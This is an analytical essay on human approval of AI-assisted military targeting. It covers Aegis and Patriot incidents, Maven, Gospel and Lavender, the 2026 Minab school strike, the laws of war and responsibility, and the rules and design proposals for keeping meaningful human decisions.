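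The Vincennes captain's approval was a real decision. He had full authority, issued warnings and waited for an answer, and could have waited longer. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. An automatic rule might have done better than the Vincennes's crew, depending on its criteria. Aegis had the correct altitude, so it would not have fired under a rule that required a contact to be descending, but it would have fired under one based on heading and failure to answer.

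### Patriot and a wrong one

Fifteen years later, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews had the opposite problem. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and most batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles.

In March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming towards the battery. The crew sent an identification query and got no reply. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

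The British inquiry found that several faults contributed to the decision made in that minute. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

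A few days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and hit it without hurting anyone. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, which nobody intended as permission to shoot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

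The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. A crew that approved every alarm would have been right more than two-thirds of the time and still shot down about four friendly aircraft.

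Blanchard and Bruun suggest asking whether users can challenge a bad output. By that test, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less of a decision to make than the captain of the Vincennes. The crew could refuse to fire, but they had almost no information suggesting that they should.

### Maven

The best-known AI decision support system in use today, the Maven Smart System, works mostly on ground targets, which reviewers usually have more than a minute to assess. Built by the American company Palantir, it combines data from many separate military systems on one screen. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, then helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

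An analyst then pursues or drops a possible target, planners choose a weapon, lawyers may review the strike, and a commander or someone with delegated authority approves it. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that a human always decides what to strike, what not to strike and when. The public descriptions don't specify which of these steps require someone to open the original image or report rather than Maven's summary.

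The comparison between 20 people with Maven and 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from Emelia Probasco, a co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, who reported it in 2024 after studying exercises of the XVIII Airborne Corps. It is rough, because communications and sensors also improved over those twenty years and an exercise is more orderly than an invasion. But even if the true ratio is ten to one rather than a hundred to one, each remaining person handles ten times the work.

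Probasco also reported that the corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. Divided among 20 people, that is 50 an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision. That rate was a goal, not a measurement. Some targets are obvious, such as a tank firing in open desert, but a building in a town might need a long discussion.

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The department's chief AI officer says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A reviewer is therefore less likely to come across contradictory information on another screen, although the older systems often failed to share data, which was also dangerous.

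### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, whose names have become shorthand for hasty approval. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to analysts, and Lavender deals with people.

The Israeli army said in 2023 that Gospel helped it produce targets at a fast pace. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 war a new machine produced 100 a day, of which Israel attacked about half. His figures don't show why Israel didn't attack the rest. Analysts may have rejected them, or the fighting may have ended first.

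Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call in April 2024. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. By these accounts, the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample by hand and finding it right about nine times in ten.

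The army denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The army also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions.

The two sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about individuals, and that people approve the strikes. They disagree about whether it predicts who is a militant and how much work the analysts do afterwards. Georgia Tech's description of both systems as decision support, with humans making the final decisions, fits either account, because even a 20-second approval is formally a human decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* warns that without privileged access it is hard to identify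 exactly what part such a system played in a particular attack. The army has published no review times or rejection rates that would settle the matter.

If the officers are right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Lavender reportedly misidentified men whose communications resembled a militant's, such as police officers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Because they were also men, confirming the target's sex would not have exposed these errors, however long an analyst spent on it.

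### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Americans struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within 38 days. These totals can be used to estimate how long reviewers could have spent on each target.

A single team reviewing the first day's targets one at a time, around the clock, would have had about 86 seconds per target (86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets). Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. Both team counts are assumptions, since the Pentagon has not published the actual number.

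| Period | Targets struck | One every | Time per target for 20 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 11 days | 5,500 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| The next 27 days | 7,500 | 5.2 minutes | 104 minutes |

The figure of 86 seconds is probably misleading, because staff had prepared many of these targets long before. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that American forces compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinised, with a further human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The last review of such a target only has to check whether anything has changed.

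The calculation can also overstate how long each person has to review a target. Several people may look at a target in turn, and each has only part of the 29 minutes. A single general who approved the first day's 1,000 targets in a two-hour meeting would have about seven seconds for each, however carefully the teams below had worked. In practice, commanders delegate or approve a list as a whole. When they approve a list, they are making a decision about the campaign, and the people who put each target on it have already made most of the individual decisions.

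The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about the number American forces struck. If those were the same targets, reviewers rejected almost none, which would be worrying. But nobody has published the two lists, and journalists repeating the reports may have used one number for both the targets suggested and the targets struck.

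Israeli forces also worked at this pace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. It also reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both the American and Israeli militaries used Maven.

In one part of the war, commanders openly removed the approval step. Secret intelligence about Iranian air defences used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit, because people had to lower its classification and pass it on. From the first day, a small special operations team had software do this in two to three seconds, with people "on the loop". *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes the team's commander's claim about the results, though he gave no number. Removing approval was easy to justify here because a false warning leads to a detour, while a pilot who waits half an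 hour for a true one may die. The main risk is that the software passes on a secret it should have held back.

There is less reason to hurry over a fixed target on land, because it will still be there the next day. Supporters of a fast campaign reply that the first day offers surprise, and that some targets, such as missile launchers and leaders, move or hide as soon as the attack begins. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first 24 hours. Their argument is a good reason to hurry over a launcher but a weaker one to hurry over a naval base that American planners had known about for years, although a base can hold weapons that its owner would use if left alone for another day.

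By July, according to reports that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Fast approval had let American forces work through the list sooner, but the war continued into November with no clear end. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

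### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included a site in Minab, in southern Iran. At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy there, shortly after teachers had told the children they could go home. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, puts the death toll at at least 157 and identified 123 of the dead as children aged 13 or younger.

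The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so the public account of the cause depends on journalists' sources and members of Congress. These accounts mostly agree on the origin of the mistake. The building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) showed that the watchtowers were gone, the building had three new public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military when the agency passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

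An analyst questioned the label as early as 2019, and others kept revalidating the school as a military target, according to reports cited in a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Kaine's office. The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that investigators found two central failures: the analyst's note was missed, and computer systems did not share data.

People probably created the old label, or at least failed to correct it. It was already wrong years before the war, and Semafor's sources blame humans rather than AI for the strike. Officials similarly told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

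Bloomberg's sources in the internal review later said that Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much, which would be automation bias. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these findings and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final call, though this is his own assessment.

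Semafor's account and Bloomberg's can both be true. A site can sit on a human-made list for years and also appear in a program's recommendations, since the program reads the list. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's part unclear, and the public evidence still doesn't show whether Maven's recommendation made any difference. If planners would have struck the base and everything labelled as part of it anyway, the software only repeated their mistake. If it moved the site up the list, or made a doubtful record look freshly confirmed, it helped cause the strike.

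There is better evidence about why nobody caught the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings to reverify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". According to Bloomberg, specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

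If CNN's sources are right, the software gave its users a reason to doubt the target, which the Patriot system had failed to do. The time available for the last review may not have been decisive either. Somebody with a recent satellite image could have seen the sports field within a minute or two, and people had had about ten years to look. The shortage of time seems to have mattered mostly by making it normal to click past a warning. A headquarters with thousands of old records to prepare by a set date can verify them all only if it has enough staff or strikes fewer places.

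Lawfare argues that the problem is the Defense Department rather than the use of AI in targeting. It points to earlier mistakes such as the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, including seven children. The argument is persuasive about the cause of the Minab strike but less reassuring about future strikes, because a faster system spreads the errors in its records to more strikes before anyone notices them.

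AI might also have prevented the strike. A program that compared old labels with new images could have flagged a "military" building with a playground, and it could have repeated the check as often as needed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. But more warnings might not have helped, because officials had apparently ignored the ones they already had.

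### The hearing of 16 September

The strike was part of the background when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body co-chaired by a Democrat and a Republican, held a hearing on military AI on September 16. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names decision support systems among its subjects and says that experts debate whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient.

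Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment and a university ethics centre. Feldstein, one of the five, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when one system integrates so much intelligence.

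The witness list included no serving officer or Pentagon official, so the other side's arguments come mostly from outside the hearing. In March, Cooper had said that AI reduced work that once took hours or days to seconds and let leaders make good decisions before the enemy could react. Six days after the hearing, two Pentagon officials added to the case at an industry conference that Harper covered. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and said that military users rebuild the process it supports to improve it.

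Cooper's argument that a person makes the final decision doesn't directly contradict the witnesses' warning that this may not be enough. If software saves an analyst three hours of collecting reports, approval becomes more of a decision when the analyst spends some of that time thinking about the target, and less of one when the headquarters uses all of it to strike more targets. Neither Cooper's assurance nor the number of targets struck shows how the time was used.

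Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. He said AI that copies existing practice can make the same kind of error faster. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

### What the records could show

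A headquarters that uses software to present targets and collect approvals could record most of what outsiders need to know. Four records would be particularly useful.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per review, and which evidence the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer could have found an error | A long review may be a screen left open during lunch |
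| Share of targets rejected, with reasons | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the system | A low share may mean that the targets were good |
| Errors caught, and errors found later | What share of bad targets reviewers stop | Nobody may look for the errors that got through |
| Warnings dismissed | Whether people act on doubts the system raises | Too many trivial warnings teach people to dismiss them all |

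Average review times would be of little use because they don't show how reviewers divide their time. The average is about 29 minutes if 1,000 targets receive 29 minutes each, but also if 900 receive two minutes and the other 100 receive four and a half hours. The second pattern could be excellent, provided that the 100 are the doubtful cases. So the headquarters should report whether reviewers spend longer on targets with old images, contradictory sources or civilians nearby. If a ten-year-old record gets the same two minutes as a launcher that a drone is watching live, the reviewers are probably approving targets without really checking them.

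The rejection rate becomes informative once somebody has estimated what share of the proposed targets are wrong. Even if every rejection is justified, the share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the rejection rate divided by the error rate. If an independent team examines a random sample of proposed targets and finds that 3 per cent are wrong, while reviewers reject 0.5 per cent, the reviewers catch at most one error in six. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10 per cent, so reviewers would have had to reject at least one name in twenty to catch half of the mistakes.

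Somebody has to examine the strikes afterwards, as Lewis recommends, to count the errors that got through, and small samples won't reveal much. If investigators study 300 strikes chosen at random and find no wrong target, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. That would still allow for up to about 130 mistakes over 13,000 targets. Investigators also can't walk around a bombed site in enemy territory, so they would miss some errors even within the sample.

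Armed forces have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew how long reviews take and what triggers a rejection could use that to design decoys. They could still show the records to an inspector general or to a congressional committee in closed session, and publish totals after a delay. For Minab, it would be especially useful to know how many other targets on the first day's list carried the same warning about old intelligence, and how many of those anyone rechecked before launch.

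## Do law and responsibility require a human decision

Records of rejected targets and missed errors can show whether human review makes decisions more accurate. If a machine turned out to be more accurate without human review, anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need a reason other than accuracy.

Suppose an armed force had a machine that answered every factual question at least as well as its best staff. It could tell a barracks from a school, estimate how many people were inside, and detect enemy deception. No such machine exists, but imagining one shows which arguments for a human decision don't depend on human skill. There are four, and some are much stronger than others.

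### Duties that fall on people

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the three basic duties as binding.

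The protocol's phrase refers to people. A program has no legal duties, so it can't break the law any more than a rifle can. If no person decides on an attack, nobody is there to carry out the duties. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgment essential for ensuring compliance with this law.

But the protocol doesn't specify how long before the attack the person must decide, or with what tools. A captain who sets Aegis to fire automatically at incoming missiles has decided on those attacks in advance. The duty to do everything feasible may even require a commander to use software. If software can tell a school from a barracks better than any analyst, relying on the analyst alone neglects a feasible precaution.

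The law therefore seems to require a person to decide on an attack, but not to approve every target separately. That person must be able to foresee what they are authorizing. An officer who orders a system to attack air-defence radars in one valley until noon knows roughly what it will hit. If the order is to attack whatever helps the enemy, the officer does not know this and has hardly decided on any particular attack.

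### Six hours against four lives

A proportionality judgment weighs military advantage against civilian harm, which have no common measure. Suppose a system correctly predicts that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy brigade by six hours and kill four civilians. Those figures don't establish whether the delay justifies the deaths.

Let A be the delay in hours, H the expected civilian deaths, and k the most deaths that the commander would accept for each hour gained. The attack is acceptable only if

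H ≤ kA

Here k would have to be at least two-thirds. Better sensors improve the estimates of H and A, but they can't measure k. k also varies, since a seventh hour may be worthless if reinforcements arrive after six.

The experts who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give the same weight to civilian deaths. They proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

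A machine could arguably meet that standard. If trained on thousands of past judgments, it might reproduce what most commanders would accept, and do so more consistently than an exhausted commander. Armed forces have also used fixed numerical thresholds. According to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer, the defense secretary or the president had to approve any air strike in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians.

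A fixed weight even has an advantage over case-by-case approval, because the commander who sets it can see the expected number of civilian deaths beforehand. If a rule permits strikes that kill two civilians on average, 1,000 such strikes will kill about 2,000. An officer who approves one strike at a time may never see that total.

This reply still depends on human judgment, but at an earlier point, because somebody has to choose whose past decisions the machine should copy, and from which wars. The Iraq rule also sent the hardest cases up to a person, whereas an automated rule would settle them. And the weight can go out of date. If the army decides at midday that it needs the bridge for its own advance, destroying it may no longer be an advantage. Of the four arguments, this one gives the best reason to keep a person close to the attack, at least where the purpose of the operation can change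 quickly.

### The responsibility gap

When a strike kills the wrong people, somebody should have to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn could create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. The programmers of a learning system can't foresee everything it will do, and the commander who uses it can't control each choice it makes. Punishing the machine would be pointless, so nobody is left who fairly deserves the blame.

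The responsibility gap is smaller than it looks, because "responsible" has several meanings. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest human mistake often leaves nobody guilty of a crime either. The state is liable for compensation and would struggle to avoid it by blaming its own software. That leaves answerability, which means having to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps lose a job over it.

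Whoever fields the system could be answerable for what it does. Navies similarly hold captains answerable when a ship runs aground, even if they were asleep at the time. An official who approved a targeting system would accept the same responsibility in advance.

That reply is a good one, but it changes what the official answers for. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 strikes and carries out 10,000, the official has accepted about ten wrongful strikes without choosing any of them. A minister who sets a speed limit accepts some road deaths in a similar way. A bereaved family may reasonably want to know why the missile hit their house, and an error rate doesn't explain that. By then, the official may have retired, engineers may have updated the software, and a headquarters may have changed its settings.

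Requiring a person to approve each strike closes the responsibility gap only if that person can find the system's errors. Otherwise the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry more about an imagined responsibility gap than a real one. They study decisions to go to war, and note that humans using decision support systems remain the "final arbiters". But if leaders come to see the software as an agent that can bear responsibility, they may feel free to stop bearing it themselves. Erskine and Miller partly base this worry on the claim that language models cannot deliberate or exercise judgment, which looks weaker as the models improve. The worry doesn't depend on that claim, however, because leaders could use a capable system to avoid responsibility as easily as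 a poor one.

### Command as a grant of authority

The state gives command to particular people, and skill alone doesn't confer it, so a colonel can't hand over a brigade to a friend who is a better tactician. The 1907 Hague Regulations required a militia to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates" before its members could count as lawful fighters. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals".

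*Meaningful Human Command* quotes Australian doctrine, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Software might take over the decision-making, but it can't acquire the other four by making good decisions.

On its own, this argument is circular. A state that defines command as something a person holds could change that definition, much as states have given companies legal rights. The argument still needs a reason why a person should hold command.

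One good reason to require a human decision is that people can refuse. A government that orders a massacre, or a general who attempts a coup, needs many officers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If software commands the force, whoever controls the software needs far fewer people. Improving the software's accuracy would not solve this problem, since it would also make the software better at carrying out criminal orders.

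Officers don't always refuse unlawful orders, and developers could train the software to refuse them. But somebody would have to decide which orders the software refuses, and in 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers had a dispute over a similar question.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed publicly over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

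The company said it objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough. That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable, so it doesn't settle whether a human should decide even if the machine is at least as accurate as a person. The company's limits also did not rule out decision support, and planners were using Claude inside Maven when the war with Iran began at the end of that month.

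The White House memorandum of 5 June took the Pentagon's side. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, this rule is largely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute, and the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

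The argument about authority mostly favours the government over the supplier. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that could switch off a system in wartime would hold a power nobody had granted it. But the same argument makes the officers more important. If a supplier's refusal no longer counts and the software won't refuse, only people in the chain of command still can, and only if they are making real decisions.

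### Weapons but not planning software

The main American rule on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the vagueness is deliberate, and American diplomats explained it in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch thinks the 2023 revision missed a chance to clarify the phrase.

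Other parts of the directive are more definite. If a weapon can't complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Its controls must show which actions operators need to take and which the system will take. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack don't need this review, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

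The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it covers a target-recognition program inside a missile but apparently not the same program producing a target list in a headquarters. Even if lawyers treated the headquarters software as part of the weapon, the officer's approval, however hasty, would probably make the whole system semi-autonomous and so exempt from the senior review.

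The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to decision support. The version in the directive requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for developing and using AI, but the principles don't reserve any particular decision for a person.

The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. By early December, no revised text appeared to be public.

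Several proposals would extend the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends counting software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that assigns drones to targets and dispatches them. As worded, the definition would exclude an aid whose targets a person approves, but the paper also proposes including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Just Security calls for the update to specify where AI agents that propose courses of action belong. The think tank memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision aids outright.

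Congress could also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would need fail-safes, a way for people to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to some decision aids, depending on how the final text defines covered systems. Records from a decision aid would be useful because they could show which choices the software made before anyone approved a strike.

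### Allied and international positions

America's allies use different words for similar ideas. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across defence, including to software that only advises. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

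NATO's defence ministers agreed six principles for using AI in 2021. One calls for clear human responsibility, and the others concern lawfulness, explainability, reliability, the ability to intervene, and bias.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a position close to that of the German study. It wants decision support systems to support human decision-makers, not replace them. It has also suggested restricting the tasks and settings in which armed forces use the systems, and slowing decisions where people need time to assess the output.

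*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the report of GC REAIM, a global commission that the Dutch government set up. The commission's members include Mary Cummings, who studied the missile operators, and Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis simulations. The report deliberately looks beyond autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI. Its central idea, "responsibility by design", is that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, in a way that supports human decisions in context. The report also proposes red lines for AI in nuclear decisions.

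| Rule or position | Does it reach decision support? | Does it require a person to decide each case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, unless the software is part of a weapon | No |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | Not as a general rule |
| NATO's principles | Yes | No |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes, directly | They want people to make the decisions on using force |
| Global Commission report | Yes | It supports human decisions according to context |

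None of the three government texts gives a commander a simple test for when approval has become too hasty to count as a human decision. The ICRC comes closest by recommending more time, but neither its recommendations nor the commission's bind armed forces.

### Command in place of control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command*, by four researchers in Australia, criticises that phrase for implying that machines have little autonomy and people manage them closely. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead, which its example of the wounded soldier illustrates.

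The model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*. A commander explains what to achieve, how much risk to accept and what not to do, and trusts subordinates to use their initiative. NATO has adopted it for its human forces. On this view, a captain who lets a machine choose the route keeps command, just as a captain who lets a lieutenant choose it does.

The proposal fits the legal duties fairly well, since the law already allows a person to decide in advance. It is also more realistic than requiring a person to control every action at speeds that make this impossible. But mission command depends on trust between people who share an understanding of the task. The lieutenant can notice that the mission no longer makes sense and say so, and can be court-martialled for abusing the freedom to act. The four researchers accept that several principles of mission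 command apply only partly to machines.

The proposal also depends heavily on what "meaningful" means. A commander who issues a broad instruction on Monday could claim to be in command of everything the machine does until Friday. That claim is reasonable if the instruction covers moving fuel, but much weaker if it lets the machine weigh civilian lives. The proposal is mainly about robots and other autonomous systems in the field, so it applies to decision support only indirectly. An aid that drafts options in line with the commander's intent could fit the proposal, but the proposal gives no way to tell whether the commander has thought about those options.

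*Meaningful Human Command* reports that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has also replaced the term "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### The agreement in Geneva

Governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that this followed 13 years of discussion and that experts have two years to draft a text. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the rules could be legally binding or optional.

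About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The American delegation had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce rules that cover most decision support systems. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes the weapons under discussion as ones that can attack without separate human authorization each time. If the final rules keep that definition, they will not cover a weapon that needs a person's approval for every strike, however little that person knows about the strike. A strict treaty could even lead armed forces to add a nominal approval step to an autonomous system to avoid the restrictions. Negotiators could prevent this by defining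 what counts as authorization, for example by requiring that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

### What a design would need

Together, the four arguments support requiring more than a person with the formal power to refuse, but less than human approval of every action. The law requires someone who can foresee what they are authorizing, which is a reason for the authorization to expire when the place, period or type of target changes. The directive already requires something similar for weapons, and the same rule could apply to a decision aid that sends out target lists.

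For proportionality, the aid should show the commander the trade-off rather than a verdict. In the bridge example, the screen would show six hours and four expected deaths, along with the weight in force and the name of the person who set it. If the commander changed the purpose of the operation, the weight would lapse and someone would have to set it again.

Answerability would have to follow the choices inside the system, since a single name at the end of the process can't cover them all.

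| Choice | Who could answer for it | What that person would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How certain an identification must be | The official who approved the system for that setting | Test results from similar places, and power to withdraw the system |
| Which old records still count | The head of the intelligence staff | Enough people to recheck them |
| How much civilian harm an advantage can justify | The commander of the operation | A forecast of the total harm, and power to change the weight |
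| Whether this attack goes ahead | The officer who approves it | Time, access to the evidence, and freedom to refuse without punishment |

A ship defending itself in mid-ocean can often do without the last row because its captain can foresee nearly everything the system will fire at. An attack on a bridge in a town usually needs it, because the reason for destroying the bridge may disappear between a morning order and an afternoon strike.
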